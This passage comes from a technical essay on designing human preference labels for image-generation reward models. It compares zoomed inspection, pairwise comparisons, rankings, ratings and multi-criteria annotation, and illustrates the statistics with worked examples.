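The three-point gain probably understates what zoom can add to a preference interface that starts from thumbnails. The plain view in this experiment already showed every picture at full resolution, so zooming only enlarged visible details, whereas clicking from a 300-pixel thumbnail to the original reveals details that weren't on the screen before. On the other hand, the fault was nearly always in view in this experiment, because blur and noise usually cover most of a picture and the researchers had picked the crops by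 hand. A rater who zooms in on the face won't see a problem with the fingers. The software also did the zooming, so the workers spent no time on it.

### Flaws people miss when pointed to them

Highlighting removes the need to search, so it can show whether people mind a flaw once they know where it is. Molodetskikh and colleagues studied super-resolution, software that enlarges a small picture and fills in plausible detail, sometimes wrongly. Crowdworkers saw the small original, enlarged to match, beside the software's version with one region highlighted, and said whether that region contained a distorted object or texture. Thirty people judged each region, and the researchers call the share who said yes its prominence.

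They first tried this on 593 regions that laboratory annotators in an earlier project had marked as artifacts. In 48.2% of these regions, fewer than half of the crowdworkers confirmed the artifact. With 30 raters, a region's prominence is uncertain by about 20 percentage points either way, so some regions near the 50% cut-off may be on the wrong side of it. The average prominence, which doesn't depend on the cut-off, was 49.0%.

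Inattention is unlikely to explain all of this. Workers had to pass a test before they started, and the researchers discarded any batch of answers with two or more mistakes on four control questions. Laboratory annotators may mark things that other people don't regard as faults.

Invented textures and broken text were among the most noticeable artifacts, while smooth, plastic-looking textures were less noticeable. Artifacts stood out most in pictures of art and text and least in pictures of nature, where incorrect grass or water still looks plausible. An AI model assigned these categories, so they are approximate. A sixth finger should score high on prominence, as broken text does, because everyone knows how many fingers a hand should have. This is an inference, since the study covered enlarged photographs, not generated portraits.

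### When inspection goes too far

If a team gives raters a magnifier and asks them to look for mistakes, the labels will reflect flaws like those the crowdworkers missed. The glossy portrait might lose because of a smudged eyelash that is visible only at three times its normal size. That would be a reasonable judgment if the image were meant for a poster, but a poor one for a phone wallpaper, where no one would see the smudge.

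Inspection can reverse a preference for smoothness, as the main study by Men and colleagues in 2020 illustrates. They ranked 155 methods of frame interpolation, which creates new frames between two existing frames of a video. In their first attempt, crowdworkers picked the better-looking of two frames. In the second, the researchers enlarged and amplified the faults, added the true frame for comparison, and asked which version was closer to it. In one pair, the smoother frame scored higher than the other in the first attempt and much lower in the second. Across all the methods, the average rank correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.54.

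Both the question and the view changed, so the tools don't account for all of the disagreement. The second ranking is clearly the better guide to accurate frames. The first may be closer to what a preference label should record for a picture that someone will only look at and enjoy.

Testolina, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2024) corrected for this exaggeration in *Fine-grained subjective visual quality assessment for high-fidelity compressed images*. Crowdworkers judged compressed photographs with zoom, amplification and flicker together, which made the measured faults about twice as large as in ordinary viewing. The researchers also collected a smaller set of judgments without these enhancements, where the rater held down a button to switch to the original. They then fitted a curve, $ax + bx^2$, that converts a score $x$ from the exaggerated view into one for the ordinary view. A score of 2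 with the tools becomes about 1. The best curve differed between photographs and between compression methods, so no single conversion applies to all of them.

A team collecting preferences could do something similar by asking twice. Raters would first choose between the portraits at the size that real viewers will see, then zoom in and choose again. The first answer shows which picture they prefer in ordinary use, and any change shows how much the newly visible defects matter. Asking twice about only a random sample of pairs would keep the cost down.

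Highlights drawn by software add a further risk, because the software may mark the wrong area or report a defect where there is none. Zhang and colleagues tested 20 vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, on 475 generated pictures with an obvious defect. The models had to say whether there was a defect, name the affected part, choose the right box around it and pick the right description. The strongest, Gemini 3.1 Pro, flagged 99.4% of the defective pictures but got all four answers right on only 53.3%. It also reported defects in about half of the real photographs used for comparison. People were almost perfect on both sets of pictures.

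Highlights from such a model would often direct raters to a part of the picture that has no fault and make them suspicious of it. Newer models may do better, but someone should check a sample of the highlights by hand before raters see them. Raters can also mark faults themselves with a brush, though that changes their task as well as what they see.

### What reaches the reward model

Labels that depend on fine detail are useful for training only if the detail is still visible in the reward model's input. Human Preference Score v2 divides its 224-pixel input into a 16-by-16 grid of 14-pixel squares. When a 1,024-pixel portrait is shrunk to fit, each square covers 64 by 64 of its original pixels, so the six-fingered hand is little more than two squares wide. Wu and colleagues, who built the model, list as a limitation that they did not study how resolution affects preferences, and they expect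 it to matter more as generated pictures get larger. Much of their collection came from generators whose pictures were 512 pixels a side or smaller, which lose less detail when resized.

The effect of losing detail depends on what else the defect is correlated with. Suppose good and bad hands look the same at the reward model's 224 pixels, but raters, who saw the full picture, chose the glossy portrait 80% of the time when its hand was fine and 20% when it wasn't. If half of the glossy portraits have bad hands, glossy portraits get 50% of the votes overall. The reward model is then trained on identical-looking pictures with contradictory labels, so the raters' careful judgments about hands become label noise.

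If glossy portraits win 80% of comparisons when their hands are good and 20% when their hands are bad, and 70% of them have bad hands, they win 0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20% = 38% overall. The model then learns to penalize gloss itself, even in portraits with perfect hands.

*Reward-Instruct* (2025) describes the low input size as typical of existing reward models, and reports that tuning a generator against them at 1,024 pixels makes fine detail hard to preserve. The method adds a second training signal that favours high-resolution quality. A team could instead give the reward model a larger input or enlarged crops, but more pixels may not be enough. According to *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (2026), the newer reward model HPSv3 does much worse on tests of visual understanding than the general vision-language model its developers started from. Before paying raters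 to inspect hands, it is worth checking whether the reward model can tell good hands from bad ones. If it can't, the team could still record defects as a separate label and train a different model on those labels.

### What to log

With each label, the interface should record the displayed size of each picture in physical pixels, the size of the loaded file, and the dimensions of the browser window. A rater whose browser zoom is set to 80% sees smaller pictures than the designer intended, and researchers can't tell this from the label alone.

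The log should also record whether the rater zoomed in, on which picture, where, for how long, and whether they did so before answering. If a rater enlarged the six-fingered hand in a glossy portrait and still chose that portrait, they probably accepted the flaw. If they didn't zoom in, they may not have noticed the hand, so the same vote is very weak evidence that they accepted it. Zooming in on only one of the two pictures is a warning sign, since the rater could find small flaws only in that one.

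Careful people probably zoom more, and most people probably zoom more when the choice is close, so a difference in labels between raters who zoomed and raters who didn't may not be caused by zooming. Switching the zoom off for a random 5% of pairs would give a fairer comparison. If the log shows that hardly anyone zooms, nearly all the labels are based on the default view, and enlarging that view will help more than improving the zoom tool.

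## Choosing between pairwise comparisons, rankings and scores

Once the screen shows enough detail, the designer must decide whether raters will pick the better of two pictures shown side by side, rank four or more, or score each one on its own, for example 4 out of 5.

Pairwise comparison is easy to explain because raters don't need to know what a score of 4 means. But as Men and colleagues point out, raters have to search back and forth between two pictures. Some interfaces avoid this by showing the pictures alternately in the same place. *In-place Double Stimulus Methodology for Subjective Assessment of High Quality Images* (2025) describes a button that swaps an original photograph for its compressed copy, and in *TECCI* (2026) raters use the arrow keys to flip between two edits of a photograph. Swapping helps less with two separately generated portraits because they rarely line up.

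With absolute ratings, raters look at one picture at a time but have to keep their own standard consistent over hundreds of pictures. Some projects still use ratings, including *DISRQAD* (2026), which adopted a five-category scale for enlarged images after a small pilot that also tried comparisons.

### From votes to scores

To turn ratings into a score for an image, researchers usually just average them. Turning comparisons into scores takes a model of how people choose. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk (2017), in *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments*, explain the one that the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed in 1927. Each picture has a true quality $q$, but a rater's impression of it varies from person to person and moment to moment, following a bell curve centred on $q$. The rater picks whichever picture makes the better impression at the time. The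 chance that picture $i$ beats picture $j$ is then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \Phi\left(\frac{q_i - q_j}{\sigma_{ij}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution and $\sigma_{ij}$ is the spread of the difference between the two impressions. Running the formula backwards turns a share of votes $p$ into a gap in quality, $q_i - q_j = \sigma_{ij}\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. Researchers often set $\sigma_{ij}$ to 1.4826, so that a gap of 1 means that 75% of raters prefer the better picture.

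The Bradley–Terry model, which underlies the usual reward-model loss, replaces the bell curve with the logistic function:

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_i - s_j)}}.$$

In these units, a 75% share corresponds to a gap of 1.10.

Suppose 30 raters judge each pair among three portraits for the tea prompt: the glossy one, the plain one and one with an awkward pose.

| Pair | Votes | Winner's share | Thurstone gap | Bradley–Terry gap |
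|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glossy against plain | 18–12 | 60% | 0.38 | 0.41 |
| Plain against awkward | 21–9 | 70% | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Glossy against awkward | 24–6 | 80% | 1.25 | 1.39 |

The gaps from awkward to plain and from plain to glossy sum to 0.85 + 0.41 = 1.26 in Bradley–Terry units, but the direct comparison of awkward and glossy gives 1.39. The usual solution is to find the scores that make the observed votes most probable. With the awkward portrait fixed at 0, these are 0.89 for the plain portrait and 1.33 for the glossy one. They predict that 61% of votes favor glossy over plain, 71% plain over awkward and 79% glossy over awkward, each within about a point of the real share. Dividing the scores by 1.10 to put them on the Thurstone scale gives 0.81 and 1.21. Fitting the Thurstone gaps directly by least squares gives 0.81 and 1.22, so the choice between the two models hardly matters.

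The awkward portrait's score of 0 is arbitrary, because adding 10 to all three scores would not change the predictions. Three terrible pictures can therefore get the same scores as three excellent ones.

If the awkward portrait lost unanimously, 30–0, the formula would put it infinitely far below the winner. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk found in simulations that discarding unanimous pairs makes the estimated gaps too small, and that keeping them makes the gaps too large unless the analyst assumes that gaps are usually moderate. They also found that estimates become unreliable when pictures are more than 2 Thurstone units apart (a vote share above 91%). The most useful pairs are therefore close enough for raters to disagree about.

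The standard Thurstone model also assumes that opinions vary equally about every picture. A portrait of someone with a six-fingered hand probably breaks this assumption, since some raters will love the picture and others will be put off by the hand. Ling, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Strategy for Boosting Pair Comparison and Improving Quality Assessment Accuracy*, give each picture its own spread of opinion, which makes the denominator $\sqrt{\sigma_i^2 + \sigma_j^2}$. If a picture leads by 1 and both spreads are 1, it wins 76% of votes. If its spread is 2 and the other picture's stays at 1, it wins only 67%. We therefore can't tell from the votes on one pair whether a picture has a small lead or a larger lead with more divided opinions.

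Sometimes no set of scores fits raters' pairwise preferences because the preferences form a loop. For example, raters might prefer a glossy portrait to a plain one for its light, the plain one to an awkward one for its pose, and the awkward one to the glossy one for its hand. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk note that such loops usually arise when raters judge different pairs on different aspects.

### Six labels from one ranking

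Developers usually break rankings into pairs before training. If a rater puts four pictures in order, the first beats three others, the second beats two and the third beats one, which makes six comparisons. Wu and colleagues count the training part of Human Preference Dataset v2 this way: 107,515 rankings of four images become 645,090 comparisons. (A click on the best of four gives only three, because it leaves the losers unordered.)

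The six comparisons from a ranking of four pictures are not independent. Six separate choices could come out in 64 ways, but a ranking allows only 24 because it rules out loops. More importantly, all six come from one person's look at one set of pictures. If that person misses a sixth finger in a glossy portrait and ranks it first instead of last, three of the six labels change.

An analyst who treats the 645,090 comparisons as separate votes will therefore report too much certainty. In the worst case, where the other five comparisons from a ranking add no information to the first, the true standard errors are about 2.4 times as large as the reported ones (the square root of six). The real figure is between 1 and 2.4 times the reported one, and an analyst can estimate it by resampling whole rankings instead of single pairs. All the pairs from a ranking should also go into the same part of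 the data, training or test. Otherwise the reward model is tested on images that the same annotator judged in its training data.

Ranking is still efficient because the annotator reads the prompt once and looks at four pictures, whereas six separate comparisons would show twelve. However, splitting a ranking into pairs assumes that the annotator would make the same choice if shown each pair alone. *Inducing preference reversals in aesthetic choices for paintings* reports that the painting people choose from a pair can change with the other paintings on display. For example, a glossy portrait may look striking beside three plain ones but tiresome beside three other glossy ones.

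### Ties and the side of the screen

In *TECCI*, raters click on the image they would prefer to see, or on a button marked "Equally Good/Bad". They use the same button whether both portraits are good or both are bad. A reward model trained on comparisons treats these cases alike, but a team deciding whether a generator is ready for release needs to tell them apart. Two separate buttons would record the difference.

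Without a tie option, undecided raters have to guess, and their guesses mostly cancel out. If ties are allowed, the analyst has to decide how to count them, and a common method gives each picture half a vote. Pérez-Ortiz and Mantiuk simulated this method and found that it made the estimates more stable but the gaps between pictures too small, because people with a slight preference often choose the tie. Suppose 100 raters would split 70–30 if they had to choose. If they can choose a tie, 50 of them do, and the rest split 38–12. Adding the half votes gives 63–37, and the Thurstone gap shrinks from 0.78 to 0.49.

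A model that expects ties can avoid much of this shrinkage. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, use the statistician Roger Davidson's extension of Bradley–Terry, in which

$$P(\text{tie}) = \frac{\nu\, e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j} + \nu\, e^{(s_i+s_j)/2}}.$$

The parameter $\nu$, estimated from the votes, describes how readily raters call a tie. If $\nu$ is 1, equally good pictures tie a third of the time, and pictures two points apart tie about a quarter of the time. The 15 experts in that study varied in how often they called ties, from 0% to 25.7% of their comparisons, and those who called more ties agreed less with the consensus.

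Raters may also favour one side of the screen. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) measured a difference of 5.1% between the two positions when people compared written answers. If two image generators were equally good and the new one always appeared on the favoured side, a bias of this size would give it about 52.5% of the votes. With 10,000 votes, that is five standard errors above 50%. Randomising which side each picture appears on turns this bias into random error.

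The experts in Zhao and colleagues' study chose the painting labelled A in 52.8% to 70.0% of cases. This is a large bias if the software assigned the labels at random, but it may not be a bias if stronger paintings tended to be labelled A.

*GenArena* (2026) uses a stricter check for AI judges. It shows the judge each pair in both orders, requires a choice each time, and records a tie if the two choices conflict. A team could do the same with a small sample of human comparisons, leaving enough time between the two showings that the rater has probably forgotten the first answer.

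### The cost of comparing everything

Comparing every pair among $n$ images takes $n(n-1)/2$ comparisons: 6 for 4 images, 1,225 for 50, and 499,500 for 1,000. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) cites the number of comparisons as a reason to prefer absolute ratings, and adds that a choice alone doesn't show which aspect of the image decided it.

A team rarely needs votes on every pair, though. Mohammadi and Ascenso (2023), in *Evaluation of Sampling Algorithms for a Pairwise Subjective Assessment Methodology*, took image and video datasets in which people had compared every pair and simulated collecting fewer votes. Some of their algorithms used earlier votes to choose the pairs likely to add the most information. With 10% of the comparisons, the resulting scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.97 with scores from the full set, and with 35%, the correlations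 for most methods were close to 1. Each set contained only 10 to 16 versions of one picture or video, and most were distorted copies, so a set of varied portraits might need more comparisons.

Ling and colleagues combine the formats by collecting quick ratings first, then using pairwise comparisons for images whose order is still uncertain. If the glossy portrait averages 4.2, the plain one 4.1 and a picture of a teapot with no woman 1.3, comparing the teapot with either portrait would add little information.

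The quadratic growth in the number of pairs mainly affects teams that want to rank many generators or score a large fixed set of images. A reward model can learn from a few pairs per prompt because it generalises across prompts.

### When average scores reverse a preference

Averaging ratings is simple, but it can rank the wrong generator first. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2022) prove this for text generators in *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation*, and the same arithmetic applies to images. The error can occur, for example, when a rater has a precise private opinion of each picture between 0 and 5 and rounds it up to a whole number.

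| | Private opinions | True average | Scores given | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator A | 2.9 and 3.9 | 3.4 | 3 and 4 | 3.5 |
| Generator B | 3.1 and 3.1 | 3.1 | 4 and 4 | 4.0 |

The rater likes A's pictures more, but B gets the higher average because rounding added 0.1 to each of A's scores and 0.9 to each of B's. The order reverses whenever the extra amount that rounding adds to B's average (0.8 here) exceeds A's true lead (0.3). Rounding never adds more than a point, so this can happen only when the generators' true averages are less than a point apart, as those of a new model and its predecessor often are.

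The proof shows that a reversal is possible, but not that it is common. If opinions of both generators are spread evenly over several points of the scale, rounding raises each generator's average score by about half a point, so the difference between them stays about the same. A reversal is more likely when the range of quality is narrow and the scale is coarse. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend a continuous scale, such as a slider from 0 to 100, which nearly removes the problem.

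People also use scales differently, and a slider doesn't fix that. Zhao and colleagues' experts studied reference paintings for each score before they started and could look back at them at any time. Even so, individual experts' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of their scores that were a 1 or a 5 ranged from 10% to 81%. If every rater scores every image, a generous rater raises all the images' scores equally. In a large crowdsourced collection, each image usually gets a different handful of raters, so some images score higher because their raters were more generous.

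Pairwise comparisons have a limitation too, because a narrow win and a decisive win each count as one vote. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that a generator can win more than half of its comparisons and still be the one people like less, if it sometimes fails catastrophically. For example, a generator that makes slightly nicer portraits 60% of the time and draws people with three arms the other 40% would win about 60% of votes.

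Their alternative is to show people many outputs from both systems and ask how likely they are to prefer one system to the other. They tested it on stories by GPT-3 models of different sizes, where they expected five preferences. The method recovered all five, while averaged five-point ratings recovered two. Because it doesn't label individual images, it suits choosing between generators better than training a reward model.

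### The same experts judging both ways

The same people have to judge the same images in both formats to show which format gives the more consistent order. Zhao and colleagues did this for PPAINT, a set of 150 Chinese paintings divided equally among flowers and birds, landscapes, and figures. Fifteen specialists from fine-arts academies took part, five for each category. They assessed brush technique, colour, composition, artistic conception (roughly, mood and meaning) and overall quality.

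The experts first scored every painting from 1 to 5 on each quality, for a total of 3,750 scores. After a two-day break, they compared the paintings in pairs, with ties allowed. To limit the work, the researchers used only 612 of the 1,225 possible pairs in each category, which still came to 45,900 judgments. The software required the experts to view each painting for at least 5 seconds when scoring and each pair for at least 10 seconds when comparing.

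For each expert and each quality, the researchers made one ranking of the 50 paintings from the scores and another from the comparisons. Agreement between the experts' rankings, measured by Kendall's W, was 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for scores, and it was higher for comparisons in 14 of the 15 combinations of category and quality. The average rank correlation between two experts was 0.739 for comparisons and 0.621 for scores.

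That test favours comparisons, because each expert's ranking on one quality drew on 612 choices when comparing but only 50 scores when scoring. Each painting appeared in about 24 pairs, so careless answers could average out. Zhao and colleagues therefore ran a control in which they converted each expert's scores into choices on the same 612 pairs, counting equal scores as a tie. Fleiss' kappa, a chance-corrected measure of agreement among several raters, was 0.373 for the direct comparisons and 0.306 for the converted scores. All five experts agreed on 42.4% of pairs when they compared directly and on 28.7% after conversion. These figures are better evidence than the gap in W because they describe single judgments, so averaging can't inflate them.

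A second control varied the number of experts. The ranking from one expert's comparisons correlated 0.860 with the full panel's ranking, compared with 0.791 for one expert's ratings. With three experts, the correlations were 0.947 for comparisons and 0.910 for ratings.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from comparison itself. That is probably partly right, but every expert had already studied and scored each painting before comparing any, and familiarity alone could have brought their judgments closer together. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule this out.

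The comparisons also took about 108 hours of expert time and the ratings about 7. The Spearman–Brown formula gives a rough idea of what the same time could have bought. If two experts' rankings correlate at $r$ on average, the reliability of $k$ experts' combined ranking is

$$\frac{kr}{1+(k-1)r}.$$

This gives 0.93 for five experts who compare images, 0.89 for five who rate them, and 0.94 for nine who rate them. Nine raters per category would have needed about 13 hours. So if suitable people are easy to find, hiring more of them to rate images may be cheaper than asking a few to compare them. The calculation assumes that extra experts would be as good as the first five. A design with fewer, better-chosen pairs would also narrow the difference in cost.

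PPAINT also shows why a team that collects comparisons may still need some ratings. Its comparisons stayed within a category, so they couldn't show whether the best landscape was better than the best figure painting, or whether either was any good. The researchers fixed this with anchors, paintings whose scores the experts nearly agreed on. For each category and quality, they chose three to six anchors with scores around 2, 3 and 4. They then processed the comparisons with Elo, a rating method from chess in which the winner of each pair takes points from the loser, and more points if the win was a surprise. After each pass, they moved each anchor 15% of the way back towards the position that matched its score. Finally, they used a curve to convert the results to the 1–5 scale.

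As a check, they repeated the work with the Davidson model. The two methods' final scores differed by 0.16 points on average with anchors, which defined what a score such as 4 meant, and by 0.28 without them. The order of the paintings came from the comparisons and hardly changed either way, with rank correlations of about 0.99 or more.

### What side-by-side viewing may change

Raters may also favor different qualities in the two formats, so consistency isn't the only consideration. A rater who sees the glossy portrait beside the plain one will easily notice the difference in brightness, saturation and sharpness, while a rater who sees it alone has to decide how bright a portrait ought to be. Comparisons may therefore lead raters to give these surface qualities more weight.

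Comparison format can also change preferences for things other than images. *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options* (Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1999) reviews experiments in which people preferred one option when they saw both together and the other when they saw each alone. In one experiment, people said what they would pay for second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in like-new condition. Those who saw both offered more for the larger dictionary, but among those who saw only one, the intact dictionary drew higher offers.

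Hsee and colleagues argue that some attributes are hard to judge without a comparison. Few people know whether 10,000 entries is a lot, but a torn cover is obviously bad. Seeing the options together makes the hard attribute easier to judge, so people give it more weight. The researchers tested this with two CD changers, one with better sound and one that held more discs. Sound quality was described only by a distortion percentage that few buyers would understand. People who saw both were willing to pay more for the one with better sound ($228 against $204), while people who saw one at a time were willing to pay more for the one that held more discs ($256 against $212). The reversal disappeared when the researchers also told people the range of distortion among CD changers on the market.

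*Choice Bracketing revisited*, a later replication of an experiment about hiring a programmer, gives weaker support. One candidate had more experience and the other had better grades. When people saw one candidate at a time, they valued the one with better grades more highly, as in the original. When they saw both, there was no clear difference, so the preference weakened but did not reverse.

In the portraits, saturation would correspond to the number of dictionary entries and the sixth finger to the torn cover. Raters comparing the portraits should therefore favour the more saturated one, while raters scoring them separately should mark down the one with the sixth finger. There are two reasons to doubt the analogy. People have seen thousands of photographs, so they may be able to judge brightness well without a second picture. Also, the dictionary's buyers were told about the torn cover,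 while raters have to find the finger themselves, and a second portrait with a normal hand might help them notice it.

The closest direct tests used AI judges. Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, took pairs of written answers and rewrote the losing answer to sound more assertive, wordy or flattering. The judges, four open language models, switched to the rewritten answer in about 35% of cases when they compared the two answers and in 9% when they scored each alone. In another test, the plain and embellished answers all followed the formatting instructions that the judges were supposed to check. The judges gave both versions the same score 85–93% of the time, but called a tie in only 2–7% of direct comparisons.

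*Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) studies AI judges of speech, so it is closer to the case of brightness. One judge, a Gemini model, showed no significant response to volume when it scored recordings singly, but in pairs it preferred louder versions and rejected quieter ones. Another gave about 85% of recordings the same score with and without added silence, but clearly favored the versions without it in direct comparisons. Coarse scores can hide an existing preference. A preference that appears only in pairs was therefore not necessarily created by the comparison.

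People judging text also answer differently in the two settings. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. *Peering Through Preferences* (2023) kept the 1–7 scale and changed only whether annotators saw the answers together or alone. The resulting preferences were inconsistent in 58% of 500 comparisons. Tied scores may explain some of this, but the result suggests that seeing two options together affects judgments even when nobody has to choose between them. The paper attributes the inconsistency to annotators attending to different qualities in the two settings.

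PPAINT offers one hint to the contrary for images. Comparing paintings increased agreement least for colour and most for overall quality. If seeing paintings together made colour differences especially striking, agreement on colour might have increased the most. But the experts were asked specifically about colour, so the result doesn't show whether colour influenced their overall verdicts more when they compared.

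No published experiment appears to have tested whether people give brightness, saturation or sharpness more weight when they see generated images side by side than when they see them one at a time. The idea that comparisons favour surface qualities is therefore a plausible hypothesis. A test would need to use the same images and the same scale in both settings, with the saturation of some images increased.

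### Higher agreement and a better target

If the hypothesis is right and raters lean on brightness, they would also tend to agree more, because everyone can see which of two pictures is brighter. Raters who look for extra fingers will disagree more, because some will miss them. A team that picks the format with the highest agreement could therefore end up with the one that best measures brightness.

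In one test, PPAINT had experts sort paintings into high, medium and low quality by discussion, then checked how often each format correctly ordered three paintings, one from each group. Comparisons did so in 92% of cases and ratings in 86%. This suggests that the extra agreement from comparisons reflected quality as experts understand it. But specialists were judging finished paintings, so the test didn't cover errors such as a malformed hand, which a crowdworker might miss.

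When a team collects both scores and comparisons, the conflicts between them are informative. *A Very Big Video Reasoning Suite* (2026) uses the separate scores instead of the direct choice between two videos when the two conflict and the scores differ clearly. That makes sense when the task has a right answer, but with portraits neither format is obviously more correct. Conflicts may be rarer when the same person scores the pictures and then ranks them, as annotators did for Xu and colleagues, because the scores can influence the ranking.

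Pairwise comparisons with random placement are a sensible default for training a reward model, since the loss function needs only an order. A different group of raters should also score a sample of the same images one at a time to check whether the winning images are good. If an image wins its comparisons but scores badly alone, someone should inspect it closely, starting with the hands.

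## Asking for one overall verdict or several specific judgments

The simplest question to ask raters is "Which image is better?", which leaves each of them to decide how much beauty, realism and fidelity to the prompt should count.

Suppose two raters would score the tea portraits identically. Both would give the glossy one 9 out of 10 for beauty and 4 for realism, because of the sixth finger, and the plain one 5 for beauty and 9 for realism. If the first rater gives beauty three times the weight of realism, the glossy portrait wins by 7.75 to 6. If the second rater does the opposite, the plain one wins by 8 to 5.25. Their overall votes conflict only because they weight the two qualities differently. A reward model trained on many such votes learns a mixture of the raters' weights, which the developer never chose.

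A longer question can be just as ambiguous. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues had annotators give one overall rating for both how good the image was, meaning its match with the prompt, its fidelity and its harmlessness, and how happy they would be to receive it from an AI assistant. Someone who loves an inaccurate picture has to fit two different answers into one score. Beauty even affected the separate fidelity scale. An image with an obvious but harmless mistake, such as a car with detached tyres in an otherwise well-coordinated picture, could score 4 out of 7, while an error that seriously hurt the picture's beauty brought the score down to 1. The same mistake, such as a sixth finger, could therefore lower the fidelity score less in a pretty portrait than in an ugly one.

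### Rules that decide the winner

A team can replace each rater's private weighting of the criteria with written rules. For Human Preference Dataset v2, Wu and colleagues told annotators to put appeal and fidelity ahead of a closer match with the prompt, but to give the prompt more weight when the images were otherwise close. In one worked example, the prompt describes a cat "with two horns on its head", and the guidelines rank a cat with elf ears instead of horns above one that is blurry and badly deformed.

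That seems right for the cats, but the rule also applies to less extreme cases. Suppose one portrait is beautiful and free of defects but has no cup of tea, while another is duller and slightly blurred but includes the cup. Under this rule, the portrait without the cup wins. A tea company would want the opposite result, and could get it by reversing the rule, even if the same annotators saw and liked exactly the same things.

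The rule had practical advantages in 2023, when many generated images were badly distorted. The guidelines also warn that machine translation could garble names in the prompts, so annotators may have found prompt match harder to judge than appeal. A team with a newer generator and reliable translations has less reason to copy the rule.

### Three ways to split the question

*Learning Multi-dimensional Human Preference for Text-to-Image Generation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes the Multi-dimensional Human Preference dataset (MHP), which contains judgments on 918,315 pairs of images. Three annotators scored both images in each pair from 1 to 5 on four dimensions. Aesthetics covers composition, colour, light and style, while detail quality covers texture and distortion, including malformed hands. Semantic alignment is the match with the prompt, and the overall score combines the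 other three with personal taste. The researchers reduced each pair of scores to a win, a loss or a tie, so 5 against 1 counts the same as 4 against 3.

In *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation*, Liang, He and colleagues (2023) had annotators mark an image's faults before scoring it. Annotators of the 18,000 images in the RichHF-18K dataset clicked on areas that were implausible or contradicted the prompt. Each click marked a disc with a radius of one-twentieth of the image's height. Annotators then clicked on the prompt words that the image got wrong, and scored plausibility, prompt match, aesthetics and overall quality from 1 to 5.

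This thorough annotation took about 3,000 hours, with three annotators judging each image and each annotation taking roughly 200 seconds. Annotators also marked faces and hands more than necessary, and the researchers had to keep reminding them to be less picky. Missing objects were hard to mark because there was nothing in the image to click on, but if a cup was missing, for example, annotators could still click on the word "cup" in the prompt.

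The third design is a checklist. In *VisionReward*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) had annotators grade 48,000 images on narrow qualities such as clarity, lighting and hands, then converted the grades into about 60 yes-or-no questions. For example, a grade of "minor errors" for hands means the hands are not "essentially correct" but avoid "obvious errors". Two annotators who choose neighbouring grades still agree on three of the four questions about hand quality, which helps explain the high reported consistency between annotators (89%).

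| Design | What the rater does | What it records about the sixth finger |
|---|---|---|
| Human Preference Dataset v2 | Ranks the images | Nothing, except through the rank |
| MHP | Gives each image four scores | A lower score for detail |
| RichHF-18K | Marks faults, then gives four scores | Its location and a lower plausibility score |
| VisionReward | Grades a list of narrow qualities | A lower grade for hands |

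(TASTE has nine criteria.) All of these designs still depend on raters being able to see the hand, if necessary by zooming in.

Results from MHP suggest that an overall verdict loses much of the information about defects. A model trained on MHP data to give each image a single score predicted 71% of overall preferences but only 57% of detail preferences, where guessing would get 50%. A model trained only on the detail labels predicted 77% of detail preferences, so these preferences could be learned. The annotators had noticed the flaws, since they marked images down for detail, but these judgments were apparently only weakly related to their overall verdicts.

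Liang and colleagues found a similar gap in PickScore, a reward model trained on users' choices between two images. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.34 with annotators' scores for prompt match but only 0.03 with their scores for plausibility. These correlations probably understate what PickScore learned, because it was designed to compare images made from the same prompt and this test mixed prompts. But mixing prompts also affected the correlation for prompt match, which was still much higher.

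A separate plausibility label can help fix the problem. The same researchers trained a model to predict plausibility, used it to select the best outputs of a different generator, Muse, and retrained Muse on them. Six annotators compared the retrained version with the original on 100 new prompts and found it more plausible 52% of the time and less plausible 17%.

### Matching the form of the answer to the flaw

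MHP and RichHF-18K use the same 1-to-5 scale for every quality. *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, the 2026 study that favours absolute ratings over comparisons, tested whether some qualities need a different kind of answer. Six annotators with postgraduate degrees in computer vision or machine learning took part in every test. Each test used 30 prompts and images from three generators, FLUX.1-dev, FLUX.2-dev and Z-Image-Turbo.

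For artifacts, annotators either scored the whole image or painted over the faulty areas. For rendered text, they answered yes or no, gave a score from 1 to 5, or judged each word. In the last test, they judged landmarks, artistic styles, and named characters and products, with or without three reference images.

| Test | Form of answer | Alpha (95% interval) | Extreme disagreement or "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
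| Artifacts | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.39 (0.27–0.50) | 62.2% disagreement |
| Artifacts | Brush | 0.82 (0.56–0.89) | 0% disagreement |
| Text | Yes or no | 0.63 (0.47–0.75) | 28.75% disagreement |
| Text | Score from 1 to 5 | 0.81 (0.71–0.86) | 18.75% disagreement |
| Text | Word by word | 0.89 (0.79–0.94) | 3.9% disagreement |
| Outside knowledge | Yes or no, no references | 0.47 (0.25–0.68) | 63% unsure |
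| Outside knowledge | Yes or no, with references | 0.57 (0.47–0.66) | 2.5% unsure |
| Outside knowledge | Graded similarity, with references | 0.64 (0.54–0.72) | Few unsure |

Extreme disagreement means that the highest and lowest answers for an image were at least 40% of the scale apart, or two points on the 1-to-5 scale.

The word-by-word method also counts unwanted words. Annotators mark each requested word right or wrong, and mark the gaps between words where extra text appears. The score is

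$$\frac{\max(0,\ \text{correct words} - \text{gaps with extra text})}{\text{requested words}}.$$

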